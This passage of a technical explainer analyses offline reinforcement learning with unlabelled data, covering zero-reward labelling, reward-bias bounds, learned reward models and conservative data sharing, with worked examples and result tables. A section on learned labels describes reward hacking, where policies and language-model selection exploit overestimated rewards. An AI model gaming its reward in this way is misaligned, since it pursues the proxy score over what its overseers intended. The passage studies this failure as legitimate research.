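Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the fraction of time that policy $\pi$ spends on the state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. The product $(1-f)\,r$ is the reward lost by using zero labels. It can't be negative, so the sign of each term depends only on which policy visits the pair more often.

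The term is positive when a step earns more than its label shows and the learned policy takes it less often than the data did. The policy then gives up reward that the labels leave out, which weakens the guarantee. If the policy takes the step more often than the data did, the term is negative and the guarantee gets stronger, because the policy collects more reward than the labels show.

Both signs occur in the A/B example at $\alpha=0.01$. In the even pool, the policy always picks A, while A makes up half the actions in the data. The term for A is $(0.5-1)\times0.9\times1=-0.45$ and the term for B is $(0.5-0)\times0.9\times0.5=0.225$, so the reward bias is $-0.225$. Measured with the labels, the policy improves on the data by only 0.025. Its true improvement is 0.25, which is larger by 0.225, the size of the reward bias.

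In the lopsided pool, the policy always picks B. B has no false labels, so its term is zero, while the term for A is $0.952\times0.95\times1=0.905$. Measured by the labels, the policy improves on copying the data by 0.43, but the true average reward falls from 0.976 to 0.5.

Reward bias in this sense therefore differs from label error. Every zero on a rewarded step is an error, but a uniform set of these errors can produce a negative bias, which is harmless. Yu and colleagues use the same sum to derive how to reweight the unlabelled transitions to keep the bias small, and they base their use of conservative data sharing on this result.

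### Sampling error and policy improvement

Sampling error comes from having too few recordings to know what follows each action:

$$\text{sampling error}=O\Big(\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)}{|\mathcal D^{\text{eff}}(s)|}}\right]$$

The denominator counts all transitions recorded in state $s$, labelled or not, so adding unlabelled data makes this term smaller. The numerator grows when the policy departs from the data, because the policy then relies on actions that were rarely recorded. In the full proof the numerator is $D+1$, so the error doesn't vanish even for a policy that copies the data. The proof also includes a term for noise in the observed rewards, which the shorter statement leaves out.

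The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ makes the bound very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, but the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900. Even with $D=1$ and no further constants, the data would need roughly 10,000 transitions in every state before the sampling term fell below the largest possible return. The theorem can therefore indicate which changes to the data raise or lower the result, but it can't predict a score in hopper or AntMaze.

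The last term of the theorem, $\alpha D/(1-\gamma)$, is the minimum improvement the algorithm must have found under its own labels. Copying the data incurs no penalty, so the algorithm departs from the data only if doing so raises the return under those labels by at least the penalty. When zeros shrink all the rewards, fewer departures raise the return enough to offset the penalty, so the policy stays closer to the data.

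The theorem's guarantee is relative to the behaviour policy of the pooled data, and pooling can lower that baseline, as it did for the walker's jumping task. A policy can satisfy the theorem by improving on this baseline and still jump worse than one trained on the expert data alone. Comparing zero labelling with no sharing would mean comparing two lower bounds, and a higher lower bound doesn't prove that the policy itself is better.

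### When the two datasets have the same distribution

Yu and colleagues expect the extra data to outweigh the reward bias in three situations. The simplest is when someone labels a random selection of a large dataset. The labelled share $f$ is then the same everywhere, and the reward bias becomes $-(1-f)$ times the true improvement over the behaviour policy. This bias is negative whenever the policy improves, and the sampling error also falls. They conclude that zero labelling helps in this case and that the wrong rewards do no harm.

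The conclusion about the bias is correct, but zero labels still hold the policy closer to the data. When a uniform share $f$ of the data is labelled, as in the even pool, they have the effect of dividing the pessimism coefficient $\alpha$ by $f$. Multiplying $\alpha$ by $f$ would cancel this effect exactly, and balanced batches cancel most of it. If $\alpha$ stays fixed and the batches follow the raw data, the improvement can nearly disappear when labels are scarce.

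Random selection also labels equal shares of each action only on average. Suppose action A has a true reward of 1 and B has 0.5, and each of 100 copies of A and 100 copies of B has a one-in-ten chance of getting a label. If A gets 7 labels and B gets 14, both effective rewards are 0.07, and the difference between the actions disappears. This would practically never happen with a thousand labelled copies of each action, but the method is used because labels are scarce. Actions with closer true rewards are even easier to confuse.

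### When the datasets differ in quality

When the labelled data are good and the unlabelled data are poor, zero-reward labels are nearly correct because poor steps earn little, so the reward bias stays small. The unlabelled data still show how the environment responds to actions that an expert never takes.

Zero labelling works best with sparse rewards and less well with dense ones, where even a mediocre step receives some reward. The quality of the labelled data also matters. Yu and colleagues expect zero labelling to fail when the labelled data are narrow and only of medium quality, while the unlabelled data are broad and of low or medium quality. Steps labelled zero may then be as good as those in the labelled data, so the labels no longer separate good behaviour from bad.

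In the other half, the unlabelled data are plentiful and better than the labelled data. Nearly all the good steps get a false reward of zero, and the reward bias can be large. Yu and colleagues argue that the policy can still improve, because the good data raise $J(\pi_\beta)$, the starting point of the guarantee.

The lopsided pool is a small example of this, and its outcome depended on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the policy stayed with the good unlabelled behaviour and did better than with no sharing, while at $\alpha = 0.01$ the false labels led it to choose the worse action. So the argument holds only if pessimism is strong enough to keep the policy near the data. It then explains how the policy succeeds by imitating good recordings, and the zero labels contribute nothing to that success.

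### When the task is long and the unlabelled data are plentiful

The remaining argument concerns the horizon $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. In the bounds, sampling error grows with $H^2$ and reward bias only with $H$. Sampling error also shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions in each state, so if pooling multiplies that number by $H^2$, sampling error grows only with $H$ too. For a long task, the reduction in sampling error can then exceed the reward bias.

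With $\gamma=0.99$ the horizon is 100, so pooling would have to multiply the data in each state by about 10,000 to meet the condition. The hopper tests multiplied the total number of transitions by 101, and a hundredfold increase meets the condition only for a horizon of about 10. The larger dataset still cuts the sampling error to about a tenth, but the argument assumes a much larger reduction.

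Adding unlabelled data also lowers the labelled share. Making the dataset 10,000 times larger this way and sampling from it at random would reduce the share to 0.0001 and make pessimism 10,000 times stronger, so the policy would do little more than copy the pooled data. The long-horizon argument therefore conflicts with the effective reward unless something like balanced batches keeps up the labelled share used in training. The theorem, which counts copies in the dataset, doesn't cover such batches.

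Hu and colleagues reach a related result in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Unlabelled data reduce the uncertainty about transitions, but the uncertainty about rewards depends only on the labelled data. With unlimited unlabelled data, only the rewards remain to be estimated. Their bound again has a factor of $H^2$ on the uncertainty about transitions and $H$ on the uncertainty about rewards, which supports the claim that long tasks gain most from unlabelled data.

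They also object that zero labels have a constant reward bias that no amount of unlabelled data removes. The objection holds for the lopsided pool, where adding unlabelled copies of A only pushes A's effective reward closer to zero. The bias is just as permanent for the even pool, but it is negative and doesn't make the policy favour the worse action.

### Why the constant is the minimum reward

The label can be a constant other than zero. If every unlabelled step gets the label $c$, the effective reward becomes $f\,r+(1-f)\,c$, which is lower than the true reward by $(1-f)(r-c)$. If $c$ is the lowest reward that the task allows, the effective reward never exceeds the true reward, so the labels don't undo the algorithm's pessimism.

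The minimum reward is usually not the most accurate constant label. The average reward would have a smaller squared error, and in the A/B example any label between 0.5 and 1 would rank A at least as high as B in every pool. A higher label becomes risky in tasks with many steps. Suppose the labelled maze recordings each take 400 steps to reach a goal worth 1, so the average reward is 0.0025 per step. If the unlabelled steps get this label, it accumulates as the hypothetical predictor's 0.01 does, and wandering over them forever is worth $0.0025/(1-0.99)=0.25$.

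The steps of the labelled route keep their true reward of 0 until the goal. Any state on that route more than 138 steps from the goal is worth less than 0.25, since $0.99^{138}\approx0.25$, so for the first 260 steps or so the policy would do better to leave the route and wander. With the minimum label, an unlabelled step never looks better than a labelled one that leads to the same place.

In a task with rewards of −1 and 0, giving unlabelled steps a reward of 0 would assign them the highest reward, so every unlabelled trajectory would appear successful at every step. Adding 1 to all the rewards first avoids this by making 0 the lowest reward.

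The walker test used the lowest reward in the target task's own dataset as its label, but that is only an estimate of the true minimum. The jumping data contained 5,000 expert transitions, and an expert jumper may never move sideways fast enough to earn the worst possible reward. A running step could then have a true reward below the estimate. Its label would be too high, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

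### When episodes can end early

Yu and colleagues write that the minimum reward can be set to zero by rescaling "without loss of generality". This is right if every episode continues forever, because adding a constant $k$ to each reward adds $k/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy and doesn't change their ranking. It is no longer right when some actions end the episode, because a policy that stops after $T$ steps collects the constant only $T$ times, so the total added depends on how long the episode lasts.

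Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each of 50 steps, then 0 for a final step that completes the task. With $\gamma=0.99$, its return is about −39.5. If the robot can also fall over after 5 steps and end the episode, falling has a return of about −4.9, which is much better than the return for succeeding. After adding 1 to every reward, success has a return of 0.61 and falling has a return of 0. The change reverses the ranking and, in this case, fixes a badly specified task.

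Research on imitation learning has documented the same effect. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a three-state task in which the learner can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode at once. Ending early is the worst choice in the version where every reward is +1, and the best choice in the version where every reward is −1. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes therefore does badly on the first version and well on the second, regardless of what it has learned.

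The state after an episode ends usually has an implicit reward of 0, as *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains, so positive rewards elsewhere make the learner prolong the episode and negative ones make it end the episode as soon as possible. In that paper's experiments, a learner with only negative rewards failed when there were several ways to end the episode. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses this effect in a landing task, where the end of an episode generally means success. It restricts the learned rewards to negative values so that the aircraft has no reason to delay.

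*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes a general remedy, which is to treat the end of an episode as a state $s_a$ that continues forever and has a reward of its own. The return from the last step is then

$$R_T=r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\,r(s_a)}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding $k$ to every reward, including $r(s_a)$, again raises all the values by $k/(1-\gamma)$ and keeps the policies in the same order. In that paper's experiments, using this closed-form formula for the final state's value made training less stable than letting the algorithm learn that value step by step.

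The rules for ending an episode differ between the test domains. Meta-World episodes always last 200 steps and continue after a success, so a shift in the rewards can't favour stopping early. An AntMaze episode ends when the ant reaches the goal or after 1,000 steps. With a label of 0, endless wandering and the time after the episode both earn zero reward, and the only reward in the maze is at the goal.

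## What goes wrong when a learned reward model labels the pooled data?

A learned reward model overestimates some rewards and underestimates others, and a policy trained on its labels favours the steps whose rewards are too high. Zero labels can't be too high when zero is the minimum reward. Yu and colleagues offer this difference as an unproven intuition for why zero labels often outperform predicted ones. The arithmetic behind it is sound, but the experiments rarely separate the effect of overestimated rewards from that of the reward model's other faults.

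### Errors in one direction and errors in both

The reward-bias term in the theorem on zero labels has a general form that covers any way of labelling:

$$\text{reward bias}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\Delta r(s,a)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the true reward minus the effective reward used in training. Under zero labelling it equals $(1-f)\,r$, which is never negative. With a learned reward model, $\Delta r$ is $r-\hat r$ for a step that occurs only in the unlabelled data, and it can be positive or negative.

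A positive term in the sum weakens the guarantee. If the predictor overstates a step's reward, training tends to make the policy take that step more often than it appears in the data, which Yu and colleagues call "exploitation". Both factors are then negative, so their product is positive. If the predictor understates the reward, the policy tends to avoid the step, and both factors and their product are positive. Errors of either sign therefore tend to weaken the guarantee. With zero labels, a step that the policy takes more often than it appears in the data can only strengthen the guarantee or leave it unchanged.

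### A hundred mediocre actions

Suppose the data contain 101 different actions for one state, and the episode ends after a single action. One action is labelled and has a true reward of 0.6. The other 100 are unlabelled, and each has a true reward of 0.2. A reward model predicts the rewards of these 100 actions with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2.

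Most of the predictions fall between 0 and 0.4, but the largest of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at about 0.7. The chance that at least one prediction exceeds 0.6 is 90%, and when one does, a policy that picks the action with the highest label will choose a mediocre action over the good one.

The table assumes that each action occurs equally often in the data and that the highest prediction is 0.7.

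| | Zero labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | the labelled one | the most overestimated one |
| Return according to the labels | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| True return | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward bias | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Zero labels also have a positive bias here, because the policy gives up unlabelled actions that earn 0.2 rather than the assigned 0. This does no harm, since the labelled action is the best. The policy trained on predictions earns no more than one that copies the data.

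More unlabelled data can make the problem worse. With 10 unlabelled actions, the highest prediction among them would be about 0.5, and the labelled action would usually still rank first. With 1,000, the highest would be about 0.85. These figures assume independent errors, but a neural network makes similar errors on similar steps, so a thousand nearly identical camera frames may amount to only a few separate draws. The network may then overestimate a whole region of states, where the policy can collect false reward on every step, as in the earlier example of an ant that wanders through the maze.

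Zero labelling can also go wrong. If one of the unlabelled actions were truly worth 0.9, zero labelling would hide it and the policy would earn only 0.6. With a learned reward model, the policy would usually choose that action, because its predicted reward would be near 0.9, above the 0.7 predicted for the most overestimated mediocre action. Which labelling is better depends on whether the unlabelled data contain a better action than the labelled data, and on how large the prediction errors are.

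People who train language models on human ratings call this failure reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the underlying tension in training that first estimates the objective from data and then optimises the estimate. It likens the problem to selective inference, in which a result looks stronger than it is because someone chose it for looking strong.

### Why pessimism does not catch the error

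The overestimated actions are in the data, so a pessimistic algorithm does not penalize them as unfamiliar. CQL's penalty $D$ does not depend on how many copies of an action have a measured reward.

Suppose the data for one state contain 90 unlabelled pushes and 10 labelled pulls. The penalty $D$ is $1/0.9-1\approx0.11$ for always pushing and $1/0.1-1=9$ for always pulling. The pull earns 0.6 and the push earns 0.2, but the reward model predicts 0.7 for the push. The push then has the higher label and the smaller penalty, so the policy pulls at most 10% of the time, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If the push is labelled zero instead, the policy always pulls for any $\alpha$ up to 0.03.

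Balanced batches help only partly. They make the push and the pull equally common and give both the same penalty, but the false 0.7 label still makes the policy prefer the push.

IQL has a similar weakness. Avoiding unrecorded actions does not protect it from a false reward on a recorded one, and its lopsided fit favours higher labels. If two equally common actions both earn 0.2 but have predicted rewards of 0 and 0.4, an ordinary fit gives the state a value of 0.2. IQL with $\tau=0.9$ gives 0.36, because it treats the noise in the labels as a real difference between the actions. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that overestimated rewards undermine the pessimism of offline algorithms.

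False zeros can also disturb training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compares zero labels with generated rewards for a car that must brake for pedestrians. Zero labels disturbed the training of IQL and CQL more than that of BPPO. The paper attributes this to IQL and CQL building each value from later values, so that errors can compound over time. It adds that stable training doesn't guarantee a better policy.

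### Unlabelled data cannot teach the reward

A reward model is trained on the labelled data but has to predict rewards for the unlabelled data. If experts produced the labelled recordings, they contain few clumsy steps, so the model has little basis for predicting the rewards of such steps elsewhere. Testing on held-out labelled transitions won't reveal the problem, because these also come from the experts. The error on them can be small even when the predictions for the unlabelled recordings are poor.

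Adding more unlabelled recordings doesn't fix this. In the linear setting of Hu and colleagues, the uncertainty of the predicted reward for a step with features $\phi(s,a)$ is proportional to

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\nu I+\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^{\top}$$

The sum includes only the $N_0$ labelled transitions. In the simplest case, each state-action pair has its own feature, and $\sigma$ becomes $1/\sqrt{\nu+n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled copies of the pair. With $\nu=1$, the uncertainty is 0.1 for a pair with 99 labelled copies and 1 for a pair with none.

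A million unlabelled copies of that second pair leave its reward uncertainty at 1 but reduce its transition uncertainty to about 0.001, because the transition uncertainty is calculated from all copies, labelled or not. In the drawer task, old recordings can show precisely how far a certain pull moves the drawer, but not whether a half-open drawer counts as a success.

A reward model is appealing because it can use a label on one step to predict the rewards of other steps that share its features. This requires the features that matter for the reward to vary in the labelled data, so it fails when all the labelled steps look alike.

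Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, prove a bound that shows where this uncertainty matters. In the same linear setting, the learned policy's loss compared with the best policy has two parts. One depends only on the recorded transitions, and no choice of labels can change it. The other grows with the reward uncertainty on the steps that the best policy would take:

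$$\frac{2\alpha_b}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\alpha_b$ sets the width of the confidence interval around the predictions. So a model can be very accurate on most of the labelled data and still produce a poor policy if it is uncertain about the steps that lead to success.

This bound assumes a reward estimate that, with high probability, never exceeds the true reward. An ordinary predictor doesn't satisfy that condition, and simple algebra shows what changes. Let $J$ be the true return and $\hat J$ the return according to the labels. The loss of the learned policy $\pi$ is then

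$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big]$$

The last bracket measures how much the labels overstate what the policy selected in training earns. In the hundred-action example, the three brackets are 0, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to the loss of 0.4. Zero labels can't make the last bracket positive, but they add to the loss through the first bracket when they understate what the best policy earns.

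### Classifiers that treat unlabelled successes as failures

VICE and RCE, the two methods that learn from examples of success, fail differently because their classifiers use all the unlabelled data as negative examples. If the gripper opened the drawer by accident in an old recording, the classifier learns to treat an open drawer as a failure.

Suppose an open drawer appears in 10 labelled successes and in 90 unlabelled steps used as negatives. A classifier that fits these examples perfectly outputs 0.1, the share of positives. If the true reward is 1, zero labelling also gives these steps an effective reward of 0.1. False negatives therefore shrink the reward much as false zeros do, so they don't by themselves explain why the classifiers did so much worse than zero labelling.

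False negatives are probably not the only cause, because VICE and RCE also scored poorly where there were few of them. Across the four Meta-World tasks, 59.5% of the shared data succeeded at the target task, so the classifiers had many false negatives. VICE averaged 21.5% on these tasks and RCE 0.7%. In the AntMaze tests with several goals, only 4.3% of the shared data succeeded in the medium maze and 1.6% in the large one, so nearly all the negative examples were correct. VICE still reached the goal in less than 3% of attempts, and RCE never did.

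The door-closing result is even harder to explain if false negatives are the main fault. The door starts closed in the recordings of the other tasks, so 99.2% of the shared data count as successes. VICE still had its best Meta-World result on this task (66.7%, with a very wide interval). Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of all the reward-learning methods to poor generalisation from few labels. Konyushkova and colleagues had improved their reward model by adding unlabelled episodes as failures, which suggests that false negatives need not ruin a classifier.

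### What happened with twice as many labels

If poor generalisation is the cause, a larger labelled dataset should help the predictor more than it helps zero labelling. Yu and colleagues tested this on hopper with CQL. They combined a million unlabelled "medium" transitions with 10,000 or 20,000 labelled ones from an expert or an untrained policy.

| Labelled data | Zero labelling | Reward predictor | Difference |
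|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 expert transitions | 64.4 ± 11.7 | 51.7 ± 8.4 | 12.7 |
| 20,000 expert transitions | 99.2 ± 3.1 | 96.7 ± 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 random transitions | 51.9 ± 2.4 | 33.4 ± 5.4 | 18.5 |
| 20,000 random transitions | 59.9 ± 5.6 | 47.5 ± 5.9 | 12.4 |

With 20,000 expert transitions, the two labellings perform practically equally. Doubling the expert data from 10,000 transitions raised the predictor's score by 45 points, but it also raised zero labelling's score by 35 without any reward model. Most of the predictor's gain therefore probably came from having more expert behaviour to learn from. Better reward predictions account for at most about 10 points, and even this figure is uncertain because the ranges at 10,000 transitions overlap.

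Other runs on the same data help to explain the low scores with 10,000 expert transitions. No sharing scored 77.1, and sharing the medium data with true rewards scored 64.6, so adding the medium data lowered the score by about 12 points even with perfect labels. Zero labelling scored only slightly lower than true rewards, while the predictor's labels scored 13 points lower.

With random labelled data, the reward predictor scored lower than zero labels at both sizes, and the ranges don't overlap. Yu and colleagues suspect bias in its predictions. An untrained hopper soon falls over, so its data contains little sustained hopping, and a model trained on that data must extrapolate to the medium data. It could easily predict too little reward for a good hop. These rows don't show that overestimation was the reason for the lower scores.

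### Did overestimation cause the low scores?

Hu and colleagues attribute the poor results of reward prediction mainly to overestimation. They support this claim with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. Using IQL, they varied the size of the reward network, the number of passes through its training data, and whether the predictions came from one network or the average of ten. They compared every variant with a penalised reward model, which lowers each prediction according to its uncertainty.

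The labelled and unlabelled data differed greatly in quality. The table shows the range of scores across the predictor's variants and two scores for the penalised model, one from the ablation and one from the paper's main experiments on the same pairs of datasets.

| Labelled and unlabelled data | Predictor, lowest to highest | Penalised model, ablation | Penalised model, main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
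| Walker2d, expert and random | 1.2 to 39.6 | 77.6 | 39.5 |
| Hopper, expert and random | 27.8 to 39.4 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 91.2 to 101.2 | 105.1 | 101.4 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 42.4 to 92.3 | 93.8 | 92.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that even a well-tuned predictor generally does worse than the penalised model. The ablation's figures support this, most clearly when the labelled data come from an expert. A network trained only on expert steps learns from mostly high rewards, so it may well predict high rewards for poor steps too. The penalty can only lower predictions, so its success with expert data is indirect evidence that the unpenalised network overestimates rewards.

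However, the two sets of scores for the penalised model don't agree. The best variant of the predictor roughly equals the penalised model in all four cases when compared with its scores from the main experiments. This comparison favours the predictor, because the best variant is chosen after the test scores are known, which an offline user can't do. But the size of the penalised model's advantage remains uncertain.

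The ablation also does not measure overestimation. A direct test would compare predicted and true rewards on the unlabelled steps that the learned policy favours, which is possible in a simulator. Hu and colleagues report that the state values learned by IQL had a large standard deviation with reward prediction and a small one with zero labelling. This shows that the predictions made the values noisier, but not that they made them too high, since noisy values can also be too low.

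In the main experiments' walker2d test with expert and random data, the policy trained with true rewards scored only 22.6, well below the 39.5 reached with the penalised reward model. Correcting overestimates can't by itself lift a policy above the result with true rewards, so part of the gain may come from labels that are lower than the truth and steer the policy away from the random data.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a direct measurement, though in another setting. Its experiment trains reward models to imitate a "gold" scorer, then uses them to select among as many as 12,600 responses to a prompt, much like choosing among the hundred actions. Every response also has a gold score, so the experiment can show when a higher predicted reward no longer means a higher true reward. Reward hacking was more pronounced when a quarter of the training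 labels were wrong, and more apparent when the reward model had less training data. Even with a large training set, the true reward could fall as selection became stronger.

### How far a better reward model helps

Some of the problems with learned labels come from weak reward models. In the example of the hundred actions, suppose the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, as in simple regression. Doubling the labels would cut the chance that a mediocre action wins from 90% to about 21%, and quadrupling them would cut it to about 0.3%. A moderate improvement in the model can therefore remove most of the exploitation, provided the new labels are informative about the unlabelled steps.

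The choice of which steps to label also matters. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly picks the next step to label, favouring steps whose reward is uncertain and from which the policy can reach states that currently look valuable. They report that a few labels give nearly the same performance as full labelling with several offline algorithms. The method requires someone who can still score old recordings on request. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues instead fixed the labelled part of the data in advance.

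Learned rewards can also work well when they come from human preferences. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward function from preferences and uses it to label the whole dataset. On D4RL, the resulting policies performed comparably to ones trained on true rewards. Sestini and colleagues stress that the reward function has to be well engineered and easy to learn, so this result doesn't extend to every predictor trained on a few labels.

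Other methods try to make the reward model more conservative on unfamiliar steps. *SR-Reward* (2025) learns a reward from demonstrations and trains it to give low scores to altered examples. This training clearly lowered the returns assigned to corrupted trajectories. *LEASE* (2024) generates preference labels for unlabelled data and keeps only those that pass tests of confidence and uncertainty, because wrong labels could degrade the reward model. However, the filter can narrow the range of data and make the model less precise.

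Calibration would also help. A reward model is calibrated if the steps it scores at 0.7 earn 0.7 on average. The model in the example isn't calibrated, even though its predictions are right on average over the hundred actions, because the action it scores at 0.7 earns only 0.2. Calibration would pull all its predictions back to 0.2, and the labelled action would rank highest. To check calibration on the older recordings, the robot's owners need true rewards for at least a sample of them. They can't rely on the labelled expert data, because the model may be well calibrated on expert steps and badly calibrated on everything else.

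## How does conservative data sharing limit the harm of wrong labels?

Conservative data sharing (CDS) gives less weight to shared transitions that look unpromising for the target task, so false labels on those transitions do less damage. It does not change the labels. Yu and colleagues designed CDS in 2021 for data with true rewards, and in 2022 they applied it to zero-labelled data. This combination, CDS+UDS, beat plain zero labelling in eight of their nine main tests.

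### Why correct labels were not enough

Sharing correctly labelled data lowered the walker's score on the jumping task by almost 700 points. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the distance between the policy and the data. They measured this distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies behave alike and grows when one often takes actions that the other rarely takes. The divergence between the policy that CQL had learned from the jumping data alone and the behaviour policy rose from 3.12 before pooling to 27.5 after it. CQL penalises this distance, so pooling pulled the policy away from jumping and towards mediocre running.

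However, a larger divergence doesn't always lower the return. In a second walker test, each task had only "medium" data of its own. Pooling raised the average divergence from 5.51 to 14.39, but it also raised the average return from 285.3 to 747.7. In a third test, each task had about 110,000 "medium-replay" transitions, and pooling lowered the average return from 1300.2 to 1112.8. The policies trained on medium data alone were poor, so they had more to gain from pooling and less to lose than the policies trained on medium-replay data, which were already good.

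### Which transitions to share

A basic rule, tried first, shares a transition only if doing so brings the data closer to the learned policy. It did well on the walker but was too strict elsewhere. In Meta-World it averaged 49.3%, below the 59.4% for sharing everything, and in three of four AntMaze tests the ant never reached the goal.

The full method treats the choice of data as part of the optimisation. It looks for the policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ that together maximise

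$$\hat J(\pi)-\alpha\,D(\pi,\pi_\beta)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ can be any behaviour policy that some selection of the shared data would produce. Nobody can search all these selections, so CDS scores transitions one at a time by their conservative Q-value:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\Big)$$

If the policy takes an action 60% of the time and the data contain it 20% of the time, the deduction is $2\alpha$. A transition therefore scores well when it has a high estimated return and the data support it. CQL already learns such values, so CDS needs no extra network.

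A shared transition qualifies if its score reaches a chosen percentile of the scores in the target task's own data:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-P_{k\%}\big\{\hat Q(s',a'):(s',a')\in\mathcal D_L\big\}\;\ge\;0$$

The threshold for sharing a transition depends on the quality of the labelled data. Expert jumping data set a high threshold that mediocre running seldom meets, while poor labelled data set one low enough to admit most of the transitions considered for sharing.

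Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the ideal version of this choice. It compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy of the target task's own data, whereas the theorem on zero labels uses the behaviour policy of the whole pool. Poor shared data therefore can't lower the baseline. The proof assumes true rewards, and the practical rule makes approximations that the proof doesn't cover. For example, it scores recorded actions instead of the actions the policy would choose. Yu and colleagues justify this by assuming strong pessimism, which keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

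### From a threshold to a weight

In practice CDS doesn't accept or reject transitions outright. It divides the difference $\Delta$ by a temperature $\tau$ and passes the result through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta(s,a)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the temperature is 2. A shared transition with a conservative value of 14 is 4 above the threshold, so its weight is $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx0.88$. A transition with a value of 6 is 4 below and gets a weight of about 0.12. Training uses both, but the first counts about seven times as much. A lower temperature would move the first weight closer to 1 and the second closer to 0.

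The temperature follows a running average of $\Delta$. In the 2022 tests on low-dimensional states, Yu and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 or above, which can make the selection quite mild. No return in AntMaze exceeds 1, so if the value estimates also stay between 0 and 1, every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

They set the threshold at the median ($k=50$) in most tests and used $k=90$ in Meta-World. The second setting is easy to misread because the formula suggests the 90th percentile, a strict threshold, but they write "top k-percentile" in the text, which could also mean a threshold that 90% of the labelled data pass.

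### Results with true rewards

In the 2021 tests, CDS averaged 70.1% in Meta-World, compared with 59.4% for sharing all the data. It also scored higher on the image tasks (74.8% against 66.4%) and the walker (1013.6 against 781.0). HIPI, an earlier method that sends each transition to the task in which it has the highest value, came close to CDS on the image tasks with 71.1% but averaged only 32.8% in Meta-World.

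With CDS, the divergence for the jumping task fell to 2.91, slightly below its level without sharing. The jumping score recovered to 1418.2, still lower than when training on the expert data alone. CDS also halved the divergence for running backward, from 12.2 when sharing everything to 6.09, but the score dropped from 756.7 to 564.8 because staying closer to the data deprived that task of useful experience.

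The learned weights mostly look sensible. When door opening was the target task, door-closing data had an average weight of 0.46, drawer-opening data 0.10 and drawer-closing data 0.02, although the algorithm had no information about which tasks involve the same object. In the large maze, transitions near the goal had higher weights than distant ones.

CDS also helped when Yu and colleagues replaced CQL with BRAC, an algorithm that subtracts the divergence from the reward. Averaging the paper's success rates for the four Meta-World tasks gives 51% with CDS, 40% without sharing and 36% with everything shared. The paper reports averages of 52.5%, 22.5% and 40.0%, which don't match its figures for the individual tasks.

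### Adding zero labels

CDS+UDS writes 0 on every shared transition and leaves the weighting as it was. A shared transition then contributes

$$\tfrac12\,w(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

to the training error, and the same weight multiplies CQL's penalty and the objective for the policy. Labelled transitions keep their true rewards and, in most of the tests, a weight of 1.

The weights change the effective reward. With $n_L$ labelled and $n_U$ unlabelled copies of a state-action pair, it becomes

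$$\frac{n_L\,r}{n_L+w\,n_U}$$

If a step with a true reward of 1 has 10 labelled and 90 unlabelled copies, zero labelling gives it an effective reward of 0.10. Weighting the unlabelled copies by 0.12 raises this to about 0.48, while weighting them by 0.88 raises it only to 0.11. CDS gives smaller weights to steps that currently have low values, so it reduces dilution much more for them than for steps that already rank high.

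### The weighting that the theory recommends

In 2022, Yu and colleagues asked which mixture of data would minimise the reward bias. Theorem 4.2 gives the answer as

$$d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

Here $d_L$ is a state-action pair's share of the labelled data, and $d^\pi$ is the share of time the learned policy spends on it. The reweighted data should consist of steps that are common under both distributions. If the labelled data contain actions A and B equally often and the policy picks A 90% of the time, the formula gives a mixture of three quarters A and one quarter B.

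This theorem is a poor guide on its own. Its formula gives a share of zero to any pair that never occurs in the labelled data, so it would discard every new route through a maze. The formula is also exact only when all rewards are equal. If A earns 1, B earns 0.5 and the labelled data make up a tenth of the pool, the recommended mixture has a reward bias of −0.08, but the reverse mixture, with three quarters B, has a lower bias of −0.22. This happens because the bias compares the policy with the data, and a policy can more easily outperform data with low rewards.

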